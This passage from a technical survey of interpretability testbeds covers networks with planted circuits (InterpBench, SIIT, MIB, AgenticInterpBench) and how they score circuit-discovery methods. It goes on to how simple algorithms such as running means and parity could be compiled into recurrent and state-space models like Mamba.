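The circuit need not come from a RASP program. The remaining model's circuit comes from research on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this, and Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified version of that circuit. One component finds the repeated name, another passes it on, and a third raises the scores of all other names.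 Each component corresponds to a whole layer of the trained network, so the answer key identifies layers but not heads. *MIB* (2025), a larger interpretability benchmark, trained its own model of this kind with 6 layers and 4 heads per layer. After a search for suitable loss weights, the final run took 70 hours on an H100, a much faster GPU.

Most of the planted algorithms are far simpler than this. More than half of the TracrBench programs apply a function to each element separately, such as doubling it, taking its cosine or checking whether it is prime, which requires an MLP but no attention. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labelled the roles of all 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits, about two per circuit.

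Training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried the InterpBench procedure on 30 further programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. A testbed made this way includes only algorithms that gradient descent can implement in the chosen parts of the network, and these may be the easier ones.

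### Do the networks contain the planted circuits?

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of each head and MLP as the share of swaps after which the network's answer is wrong. For programs that output a number, an answer counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. Components in the circuit should have large effects, and the others should have none. Tracr networks necessarily show this pattern. In networks trained with plain IIT, components outside the circuit often have large effects, even though the networks match the algorithm on every swap inside the circuit. So the problem in the 3x + 2 example arises in practice.

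SIIT largely removes the effect of components outside the circuit. Their median effect is zero in all 16 main models and the IOI model. The largest effect is 0.09, in the `frac_prevs` model, and in most models none exceeds 0.01. Components inside the circuit usually have an effect of 1, though this falls to about 0.14 for some components of a program that extracts unique tokens.

A circuit found in a naturally trained network has a much less distinct boundary. For the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues measured an average effect of 0.028 inside the circuit and 0.009 outside it, excluding the first MLP, whose status is unclear. Some components outside the circuit have larger effects than some inside. Either the published circuit is incomplete or GPT-2 spreads the computation over many components that can replace one another. In the planted version, every effect inside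 the circuit is at least 0.48 and every effect outside is at most 0.001.

These measurements use the same kind of swap as the training did, so Gupta and colleagues repeated them with two other interventions. Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs, gave much the same result. But under zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, at least one component outside the circuit has an effect in eight of the 16 main models. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far, the median effect of components outside the circuit is 0.75 and the largest is 1. In a spam detector, zeroing any component of the circuit changes nothing, but zeroing one outside it changes a tenth of the answers.

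Gupta and colleagues say this result may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely true, or it may only confirm the common view that zero ablation is unreliable, because it can put a network into states that it never reaches by itself. The loophole in the strictness loss fits the second reading. If a component always outputs the same vector, swaps and mean ablation have no effect because they replace the vector with itself. Zero ablation removes the vector, which later layers rely on. Such a component carries no information about the input, so it is reasonable to leave it out of a description of the algorithm.

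Another of Gupta and colleagues' measurements suggests that many components outside the circuit are not constant. They replaced all components outside the circuit with their averages at once and measured how often the network was still right. The last column of the table gives the result for seven of the models.

| Task | Largest effect outside, swap | Largest effect outside, zero ablation | Accuracy with everything outside at its average |
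|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Compare bracket fractions | 0.00 | 1.00 | 53% |
| Copy the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63% |
| Label tokens as rare or common | 0.01 | 0.11 | 95% |
| Remove repeated neighbours | 0.00 | 0.07 | 83% |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 89% |
| Classify emojis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

If these components were constant, replacing them with their averages would leave the accuracy at 100%. They must vary somewhat, by amounts that rarely change an answer individually but can add up. For `frac_prevs`, whose answers are fractions between 0 and 1, setting everything outside the circuit to its average leaves only 29% of answers within 0.1 of the original output, and 84% within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many components at once is a drastic intervention that also harms the performance of naturally trained networks. That is true,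 but this intervention is also the usual test of faithfulness, and the planted circuit of `frac_prevs` would fail it.

The models in which no component outside the circuit has an effect under zero ablation tend to perform the simplest tasks. Seven of these eight models either copy their input or look up an answer for each token separately, such as whether a word's length is odd. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reviewed the models that were public at the time. They judged that some did not work as intended and others only memorised, and named five as the most robust. In all five, at least one component outside the circuit has an effect under zero ablation.

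### How closely the networks resemble trained ones

Gupta and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that SIIT networks are realistic. First, they compare weight histograms for `frac_prevs` using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network is 6.87 for the Tracr network, 0.16 for the SIIT network and 0.12 for the IIT network. This confirms that the mass of exact zeros is gone. But a histogram doesn't record how the weights are arranged, so it cannot show that the networks compute in similar ways.

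The second comparison is more relevant to a testbed. ACDC, a circuit discovery method, removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Gupta and colleagues ran it at many thresholds on each kind of network, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and measured the remaining accuracy. They then correlated these accuracies with those of ordinarily trained networks at the same thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation was 0.57 for Tracr networks, 0.80 for SIIT and 0.86 for IIT.

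On both measures, plain IIT comes slightly closer to ordinary training than SIIT does. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a firm claim, but they suggest that IIT networks may score higher because nothing constrains their unused components. If so, constraining those components makes the known circuit more reliable but the network somewhat less realistic. For the ACDC comparison, they gave the trained networks the same size as the Tracr networks, without the spare heads that the benchmark models have, so the evidence is for somewhat simpler networks than those in the benchmark.

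### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model performs one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. Gupta and colleagues note that their models have too few features to show superposition. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore used SIIT to plant several circuits with shared MLPs in one transformer. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

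They first designed circuits by hand for four tasks. One checks whether brackets balance, one checks whether there are more opening than closing brackets, and two remove repeated letters in different ways. They trained each circuit into a separate transformer to check that it could be learned. To combine the tasks, they started every input with a token that identifies the task, and reserved one attention head for reading it. The simple model runs all the individual algorithms and uses the output of the one for that task.

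Swaps between tasks cause a problem that single-task models do not have. If the base is a string of letters and the swap changes its task to bracket matching, the bracket algorithm receives letters, for which its output is undefined. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore replace each token outside the new task's vocabulary with a random one from it. Restricting swaps to inputs from the same task would also avoid the problem, but then no swap would change the task, and the network would get no training signal for the head that reads the task.

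They also changed the training. The original strictness loss intervenes on one unused component at a time, which they suspected allows backup behaviour. Two unused heads could both carry useful information, and a later MLP could ignore whichever head's output was inconsistent with the rest. In their version, each unused component has a 50% chance of being included in each intervention, so the network cannot rely on any of them. They also add the three losses together and make one update instead of three, which works once the optimiser gives less weight to past gradients. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 models they later added to InterpBench, most of which score at least 99.9% on both accuracies. Because the new loss intervenes on many components at once, it should also reduce the small joint effects found in the original 16 models, though Gupta and colleagues report detailed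 ablations only for those 16.

The combined models are public under the name *polysemantic benchmarks*, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not have time to check whether the models' neurons are polysemantic. They had also planned to analyze the models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, each active on few inputs. They foresaw that if an autoencoder failed to recover the planted variables, the cause could be either the autoencoder or SIIT not having planted the variables as intended. A compiled network doesn't have this ambiguity, because its variables are in known directions by construction.

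### Planting below the level of heads

InterpBench uses SIIT to fix which head or MLP holds a variable, but training determines everything inside that component. A head can do its part through the positions it attends to, the information it copies from them, or both, and the answer key doesn't record which. The key also doesn't record the direction in an MLP's output that represents a variable, which feature-finding methods try to discover.

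*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines the interventions needed for a finer key, called distributed interchange interventions, which act on subspaces. One could apply the IIT loss to the subspace meant to hold a variable and the strictness loss to the directions meant to hold nothing. Gupta and colleagues list this as future work and name sparse autoencoders among the methods it would help to evaluate. IIT has worked at a finer level than whole components from the start, as Geiger and colleagues planted three variables in three slices of one vector in a recurrent network. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) used a related method to give language models that read whole chunks of words an internal representation of the letters.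 The goal was to improve performance on tasks such as reversing or unscrambling words, so the work did not produce a testbed.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered planting in subspaces but decided against it. They could have forced neurons to be polysemantic by assigning several variables to overlapping sets of neurons, but they wanted to see whether gradient descent would produce polysemantic neurons without this constraint. An experimenter who fixes the directions knows exactly what a feature-finding method should return, but also decides in advance how the features overlap, which is something researchers would like to learn from trained networks.

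## How planted circuits are used to score interpretability methods

The answer key for a planted circuit is a list of edges. Circuit discovery methods also return edges, so a method can be scored by comparing its list with the key. But most methods have a setting that changes which edges they return. ACDC, for instance, keeps more edges when its threshold is lower. A comparison of methods shouldn't depend on how someone chose these settings.

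### Turning a ranking into a score

Gupta and colleagues therefore score each method across its whole range of settings. At each setting, they calculate the true positive rate (the share of planted edges that the method keeps) and the false positive rate (the share of unplanted edges that it keeps). Plotting the first against the second gives the ROC curve, and the area under it (AUROC) is the method's score on that network. The area is 1 if every planted edge ranks above every unplanted edge, and about 0.5 if the order is random.

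In an invented example, a network has one MLP and two attention heads, A and B. The planted circuit runs from the input through the MLP and head A to the output, and head B is not part of it. A method gives the five edges the following scores, and we lower the threshold at each row to keep one more edge.

| Edge (invented) | Planted? | Score | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
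| head A → output | yes | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0 |
| input → MLP | yes | 0.70 | 2/3 | 0 |
| head B → output | no | 0.40 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP → head A | yes | 0.30 | 1 | 1/2 |
| input → head B | no | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second half, so the area under it is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, or about 0.83. Counting pairs gives the same number. There are six ways to pair a planted edge with an unplanted one, and the planted edge ranks higher in five of them. In the sixth, the unplanted edge from head B to the output outranks the planted edge from the MLP to head A.

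The area depends only on the order of the edges, but choosing a single circuit requires a cutoff. Keeping the top three edges in the example would include one wrong edge and miss one planted edge. The structural Hamming distance counts both kinds of error, so here it would be 2. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use this measure on 16 InterpBench models and the IOI model. Their method records activations and uses sparse linear regression to predict each component from earlier ones, without any interventions. They report that it matches attribution patching in accuracy with a fraction of the compute. Scoring both methods against the planted circuit is useful because it doesn't favour methods designed to maximise faithfulness.

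### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models. ACDC works backwards from the output and tests each edge with an intervention. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many, and a second version does the same for edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each swap without running it separately, by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to that activation. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

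The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's area on a randomly chosen model is larger than the other method's area on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC against | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

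The result in the first row was new at the time. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, had compared it with SP mainly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and found the two about equally good. Hand-found circuits may be wrong, and a method then loses points where it is right and the reference circuit is not, which makes differences between methods harder to see. More reliable reference circuits may not be the only reason for the clearer result, because the two comparisons also used different networks.

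The result for SP on edges deserves less weight. Gupta and colleagues count it as significant, but its effect size of 0.54 is below what they class as small. The effect size and the p-value of 0.028 also don't fit the test they name, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 scores per method, that effect size would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published p-values look like those of a paired test, which compares two methods model by model and can detect a small difference if it is consistent. Even then, 0.028 would not be significant after a standard correction for the ten comparisons that five methods allow. Gupta and colleagues also take the lack of a significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC to mean that EAP-IG is as good on these tasks, but 16 models are too few to show that two methods are equal.

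The ranking also varied between networks. On a network that checks whether each word's length is odd or even, ACDC did worse than every method except EAP, and nobody has explained why. For all but five tasks, ACDC's area under the curve, measured over edges, was at least as high on the compiled (Tracr) version of the network as on the trained version.

### Small gradients

Plain EAP came last by a wide margin. Gupta and colleagues think the cause may be the very small gradients they found in their models, which have little to do with circuits. They suspect the gradients are small because the models were trained until every swap gave the right answer. Once a network's predictions are that confident, a small change in an activation may hardly affect its output, although a full swap would reverse the answer. EAP extrapolates from the small change, so it would miss the effect of the full swap.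 EAP-IG also samples gradients between the two inputs, where the output has to change at some point, so its good results fit this explanation.

Small gradients alone wouldn't harm EAP's score. Shrinking them all by the same factor would change neither the order of the edges nor the area. The gradients must also be misleading about which edges matter more. SP differs because it weighs gradients against a fixed penalty for keeping components, so the penalty would dominate if the gradients were uniformly small.

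Later results suggest that the problem affects some planted networks much more than others. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran EAP 30 times on each of ten InterpBench tasks and measured how often the circuits it found gave the same answer as the full network. The average was above 95% on eight tasks but only 59% and 26% on the other two, where EAP-IG reached 100%. EAP's poor results in 2024 may therefore partly reflect how far the training went, and a testbed made with the same kind of training could put any gradient-based method at a disadvantage.

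### Testing the faithfulness score

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually choose between circuits by faithfulness. Geng and colleagues used networks with planted circuits to test this score separately from the methods that search for circuits. They asked whether the worse of two circuits with the same number of edges can get the higher faithfulness score.

They made candidate circuits by removing some edges from the planted circuit and adding equally many from outside it, changing anywhere from a single edge to three quarters of the circuit. For each candidate, they calculated faithfulness and a second score they call Q. Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full network's on 100 inputs. Q is the share of answers on 100 other inputs for which the circuit agrees with the full network, and they treat the circuit with the higher Q as the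 better one. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the lower Q scores higher on faithfulness.

Three kinds of replacement gave very different rates across the ten tasks:

| Replacement used for faithfulness | Misranked pairs of candidates |
|---|---|
| Values from other inputs (resampling) | 0.7–16.3% |
| Averages | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 8.4–70.2% |

When faithfulness misranked a pair of circuits under resampling, choosing the higher-scoring one lowered Q by a median of about half a percentage point, although roughly a quarter of the misranked pairs lost at least five points. Under zero replacement the median loss was almost 14 points. On a task that swaps neighbouring elements, zero replacement misranked the planted circuit against 72% of the candidates, and the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often on average than the other.

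The rates for zero replacement are high partly because Geng and colleagues always measure Q under resampling. A circuit that works well when the rest of the network is set to zero, but badly when the rest takes values from other inputs, therefore counts as the worse circuit by definition. Some of those verdicts would presumably change if Q were measured under zero replacement. The resampling figures don't have this problem, but even there one measure compares whole probability distributions and the other only the top answer, and a small shift in probability can change an answer that was nearly tied. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this. They also state that a circuit can match the network's answers without being the actual mechanism, so they establish only a failure to rank circuits by behaviour. One could instead call the candidate with more planted edges the better one, which would make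 fuller use of the answer key.

Misranking also occurred among circuits found by real discovery methods. On InterpBench, faithfulness under resampling misranked between 2.5% of pairs (for EAP-IG) and 16.2% (for SP on edges), but the average loss was at most 0.34 points. On four tasks in naturally trained language models, misranking rates were 13.2% to 24.4%, and average losses were between about one and two points.

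Geng and colleagues think faithfulness misranks circuits because replacement changes the inputs of the remaining components, so the score partly depends on how well a circuit happens to work with the replaced values. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked, including on held-out inputs, with 50 pairs from InterpBench and 50 from the natural models. They restored the original values of some excluded connections without changing either circuit. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration made the better circuit score higher on faithfulness, including on the held-out inputs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

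This supports their explanation, but the search made a positive result easier to find. It tried up to 50 sets per case, some of which restored 80% of the groups, and restored values can supply information that the circuit would never compute itself. A useful check would be to measure how often the same search can overturn a ranking that was correct to begin with.

### Scoring explanations of components

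*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses planted circuits to grade explanations of what components do, which a list of edges doesn't provide. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives a language model agent one of 84 InterpBench circuits with some example inputs and outputs. The agent must assign each of the circuit's components to one of five roles, describe what it does in words, and identify the whole network's task. The correct answers come from the RASP programs, since each component corresponds to a known variable. In `frac_prevs`, for instance, the MLP is an "indicator" that marks each "x", and the attention head is an "aggregator" that averages the marks.

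The agent, HyVE, examines a component's activations, forms a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. Human graders mostly agreed with the models on a sample of ten tasks.

| Model running the agent | Correct role | Description score | Correct task | Code that ran |
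|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the role column are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers", which transform each element separately. An agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are harder to guess, and the best model earned only 59% of the available points for them. The three stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often at later steps, by designing a test that didn't address the whole hypothesis or by writing code that crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code didn't run.

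Inferring the task correctly is weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on 31 of the tasks as an ordinary coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps, it identified the task just as often. Yet it performed an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four cases it inferred the task from the examples without ever loading the network. The planted circuit is useful here because its individual components are labelled, and an agent can learn much less about those components from the examples alone.

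The benchmark paper also reports a test of HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. Human graders accepted eight of ten component descriptions from Claude and six from GPT-5.4, but only one from Gemini, which had the highest description score on the planted circuits. Gemini often described a component as a cause of the answer when the two were only correlated. Ten components are a small sample, but SIIT networks may give an agent few chances to make this mistake, since their training discourages components outside the planted circuit from affecting the answer.

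### What MIB takes from planted and natural models

*MIB* relies mostly on natural models. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits for these, so MIB scores discovery methods by faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

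Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for a contrasting input, and "empty" is the network with every component replaced. A circuit with f = 1 has the same preference as the full network. MIB calculates f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two scores from the curve. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that perform well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the full network, including where a component worsens the network's performance.

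The best and worst possible values of these scores are hard to know for a natural model. *MIB* gives this as its reason for adding one planted network, its version of the IOI model, on which it can report the area under the ROC curve. The following table compares some of the results with those for the same task in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Planted IOI model: area under ROC curve (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from full network (lower is better) |
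|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Testing every edge by intervention | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Plain EAP does about as well here as one version of EAP-IG, which again suggests that its failure in 2024 was not typical of planted networks. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions, matches that version of EAP-IG on the planted model but scores far below it on GPT-2.

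Testing every edge by intervention, which is the calculation that EAP approximates, has the best score on GPT-2 but does worse than chance on the planted model, with an area of 0.28. MIB suggests that the cause may be the small number of examples, since the method is slow, and adds that testing edges one at a time can miss their joint effects. However, too few examples would make the ranking noisy, and noise should pull the area towards 0.5. A single planted network isn't enough to tell whether the result comes from a flaw in the method or a peculiarity of the model.

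MIB's second track tests how well methods locate a particular variable in a network, and it uses no planted networks. For the sum 17 + 25, the variable might be the carried 1. If an experimenter replaces the activation at the proposed site with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. For most tasks, the score is the IIA over many such swaps. A search method trained on the swaps did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports large improvements in a later competition on MIB from methods that allow non-linear transformations of the activations. These more flexible methods might be better at finding the variable, or at constructing something that behaves like it. Testing them on a network with the variable planted in a known subspace would help distinguish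 these two explanations.

### What a testbed must supply

These cases suggest two requirements for a testbed in any architecture. The first is an answer key with the same level of detail as the methods' output. InterpBench labels each attention head as a whole, but the five methods in the 2024 comparison treat a head's queries, keys and values as separate nodes. Gupta and colleagues therefore had to count a head as found if a method found any of these parts, so the scores didn't reflect whether it had chosen the right one. Geng and colleagues needed edges, but the benchmark evaluates its circuits by components. To reproduce the planted computation exactly, they had to keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which for one task increased the number of edges from the 30 listed to 587.

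The choice of unit, such as components or edges, can affect a circuit's score more than the method used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits in five natural language models and tested them by keeping either only the chosen edges or all outgoing edges of the chosen components. Keeping all outgoing edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In a testbed for recurrent networks, the same connection occurs at every time step, so the answer key must state whether it counts once or once per step. A key that names only the state as a whole cannot be used to score a method that returns directions in the state.

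The other requirement is enough networks to separate methods statistically. In the usual paired test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test), five networks can never give a p-value below 0.05, even if one method wins on all five, and detecting small differences takes many more networks. The networks should also differ from one another, since a method that works on a network that doubles each number will probably work on one that triples it. Methods that learn from some circuits how to find others need still more networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes InterpBench, with 86 models, as too small for training and testing such a method. It set up 25 cases for development and 16 for the final test, keeping related cases together, and had to add its own networks to reach those numbers.

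## Compiling programs into recurrent and state-space networks

A compiler produces a labelled network for every program, so it would be the easiest way to get a large testbed for a new architecture. The compiler needs a source language whose basic operations the architecture can perform directly, a block of weights for each operation, and a proof or test that the assembled network carries out the program. RASP does not suit recurrent networks because they work by updating an internal state symbol by symbol, which *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) calls "tricky if not impossible to write in RASP".

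### A running mean

The program `frac_prevs` computes the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x". Tracr needs only one attention head for the averaging, because attention averages natively. A recurrence adds, so to keep a mean it must shrink the old value a little at every step:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − mₜ₋₁)/t

Here xₜ is 1 if the token at step t is "x" and 0 otherwise, and m₀ is 0. The formula multiplies the old state by 1 − 1/t and adds xₜ/t. The factor on the old state is called the gate. On "xacx", the recurrence gives the same output as the compiled transformer:

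| Step | Token | Gate | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | 0 + (1 − 0)/1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 1/2 | 1 + (0 − 1)/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 2/3 | 1/2 + (0 − 1/2)/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 3/4 | 1/3 + (1 − 1/3)/4 | 1/2 |

The gate changes with t, so an earlier layer has to count positions and pass the count on. A constant gate would give an average that favours recent tokens.

Mamba can produce this gate, and so keep a running mean, if an earlier layer supplies the right functions of t. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Danielle and Paulo describe how Mamba computes its gates. Each gate is exp(ΔA), where A is a negative number fixed by training and Δ is a positive number that depends on the current input. Δ equals ln(1 + eᶻ), where z is a linear function of that input. With A = −1, the gate is 1/(1 + eᶻ), which equals 1 − 1/t when z = −ln(t − 1). At the first step z would be infinite, but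 the state starts at zero, so any gate works. Mamba also multiplies whatever it writes into the state by the same Δ, which is about 0.69 at step 2 and 0.29 at step 4. A running mean requires factors of 1/2 and 1/4 at those steps, so the compiler must correct for the difference elsewhere in the layer.

The programmer could instead keep two running counts, one of the "x" tokens and one of all tokens, and have an MLP divide the first by the second. The two networks give the same outputs on every input, but they need different answer keys. If an experimenter replaces the state after step 2 of "xacx" with the state after step 1, the mean in the first network becomes 1 while the position counter in the earlier layer is unaffected, so the last two outputs are 2/3 and 3/4. In the second network both counts become 1, and the last two outputs are 1/2 and 2/3. Swaps between different time steps have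 no counterpart in the RASP program, so the answer key's predictions for them must come from the recurrent program.

### Parity

Parity is an even simpler program for a recurrent network, which can keep it in a single number:

hₜ = (1 − 2xₜ)hₜ₋₁, with h₀ = 1

The gate is +1 when the bit xₜ is 0 and −1 when xₜ is 1, so every 1 flips the sign of the state. A state of +1 means the number of 1s so far is even. The table shows the state at each step for the input 1, 0, 1, 1, first unchanged and then with the state after step 2 replaced by +1. The replacement is the state after two steps on the source input 1, 1.

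| Step | Bit | State | State with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 (from the source) |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

The program predicts this result, since an even prefix followed by two 1s has an even number of 1s in total.

One can prove that the network is correct for inputs of any length. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, define what it means for a recurrent layer to implement a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. There must be a function g that translates every state H the layer can reach into a state of the automaton, such that

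g(layer's update of H on symbol w) = automaton's update of g(H) on symbol w

This has the same form as the condition for causal abstraction. For parity, g maps +1 to "even" and −1 to "odd", so there are four cases to check, one for each pair of state and input symbol. Because the network repeats the same update at every step, those four cases cover all inputs. They also cover every swap of the state, since the condition doesn't depend on which input the state came from.

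Even tiny networks are worth checking this way. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) gives the same parity recurrence, but its text sets the gate to 0 instead of 1 when the input is 0. This is evidently a slip, but in a network built from that text, the state would become 0 at the first input of 0 and stay there.

A network with only this one number in its state would be a poor testbed, because any swap would replace its whole state. Adding the running mean as a second number fixes this. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the final state is then −1 for parity and 3/4 for the mean. If the experimenter swaps only the parity after step 2, the final state should be +1 and 3/4. No four-bit input has both an even number of 1s and a mean of 3/4, so a method that located the wrong part of the state would be unlikely to produce this pair.

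### Why Mamba cannot use this solution

Mamba's gate is the exponential of a negative number, so it lies between 0 and 1 and cannot be −1. Danielle and Paulo explain that this keeps the state from growing exponentially and makes training stable. Sarrof and colleagues prove that no state-space model with non-negative gates can recognise parity at finite precision on inputs of every length, however many layers it has.

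The proof considers an input of all 1s. Each number in the first layer's state then follows the same rule at every step, h ← ah + b, with a at least 0. The number can only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same, whereas parity alternates forever. At finite precision the layer's output eventually stops changing, so the next layer also receives a constant input, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. Grazzi and colleagues extend the result to networks whose gate is a matrix that mixes the numbers in the state. To compute parity, such a network needs at least one gate matrix with an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches some direction.) DeltaNet, another recurrent architecture, also fails this condition.

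Trained models show the same limits. Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 27 formal languages with inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested it on inputs of up to 100. Eighteen of these languages are regular (a finite automaton can recognise them). Mamba learned all 11 that its gates should allow and stayed accurate on the longer inputs, but did poorly on the other seven. LSTMs, which are older recurrent networks with a non-linear update, learned all 27 languages. Grazzi and colleagues changed Mamba so that its gates could range from −1 to 1 and trained it on parity with sequences of up to 40 bits. On sequences of 40 to 256 bits, the modified version scored perfectly, while the original scored at chance. They also trained modified models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text, with results comparable to those of the original designs. Someone who wants to plant parity in a state-space model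 could therefore use this variant, though an interpretability method that passed the test would have been shown to work on a slightly different architecture.

The theorem doesn't rule out planting parity in standard Mamba for inputs of limited length. The network can count the 1s in its state and have an MLP look up whether the total is odd. For ten bits, the lookup table has 11 entries. Grazzi and colleagues point out that the count needs more bits of storage as the input grows, and that networks find the odd-even function hard to learn. A compiler avoids the second problem because it doesn't learn anything. But the planted algorithm is now a different one. The inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 leave the counting network in states 0 and 2, while the sign-flipping network's state is +1 for both. Both networks would score perfectly on interchange interventions that treat the state as a parity bit, even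 though the counting network's state holds the full count and the sign-flipping network's state holds only parity.

Sarrof and colleagues also show that, at finite precision, a state-space model with non-negative gates can handle exactly the star-free regular languages, meaning those that can be recognised without counting modulo some number. For example, "every 0 is followed by a 1" is star-free, but parity is not, because it requires counting modulo 2. A known procedure decides whether an automaton's language is star-free, so a compiler could reject an impossible program before trying to build it.

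| What the network tracks | Gate it needs | Available in Mamba? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether "x" has occurred | 1 | Approximately |
| The last bit written to memory | 1 to keep it, 0 to overwrite it | Approximately |
| Mean so far | 1 − 1/t | Yes, if an earlier layer supplies t |
| The previous token | 1/4 | Yes |
| Parity | 1 or −1, depending on the bit | No |
| Number of 1s modulo 3 | A matrix that mixes parts of the state | No |

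The two entries are marked "approximately" because exp(ΔA) never reaches exactly 0 or 1. A large Δ brings it close to 0 and a tiny one close to 1, but errors in a gate compound over time. With a gate of 0.999, only 37% of a stored value remains after 1,000 tokens. A compiler would have to make Δ small enough for the computer to round the gate to 1, then compensate for the effect on what the network writes. Sarrof and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the gate to be any smooth function of the input. That is reasonable for a theory of what is possible, but anyone who wants actual Mamba weights still has to solve it.

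### Temporal logic as a source language

The closest thing to a compiler for state-space models is a proof in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026), which shows how to translate any formula of a certain logic into the weights of a state-space model. The formulas describe the past of a sequence. "Previously φ" is true if φ has held at some position up to now, and "yesterday φ" is true if φ held at the position just before. "φ since ψ" is true if ψ has occurred and φ has held at every position after it. Formulas can also contain "and", "not" and comparisons between counts.

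Every part of a formula gets its own dimension. The network evaluates the innermost parts in its first layer and works outwards, so it has as many layers as the formula has levels of nesting. "And" and "not" need no memory. The other operators each have an update, followed by a small MLP that turns the result back into 0 or 1:

| Operator | Update | On "xacx" | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously "x" | h ← h + x | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
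| Yesterday "x" | h ← h/4 + x | 1, 1/4, 1/16, 1 + 1/64 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| No "c" since "x" | h ← (1 − c)h + x | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
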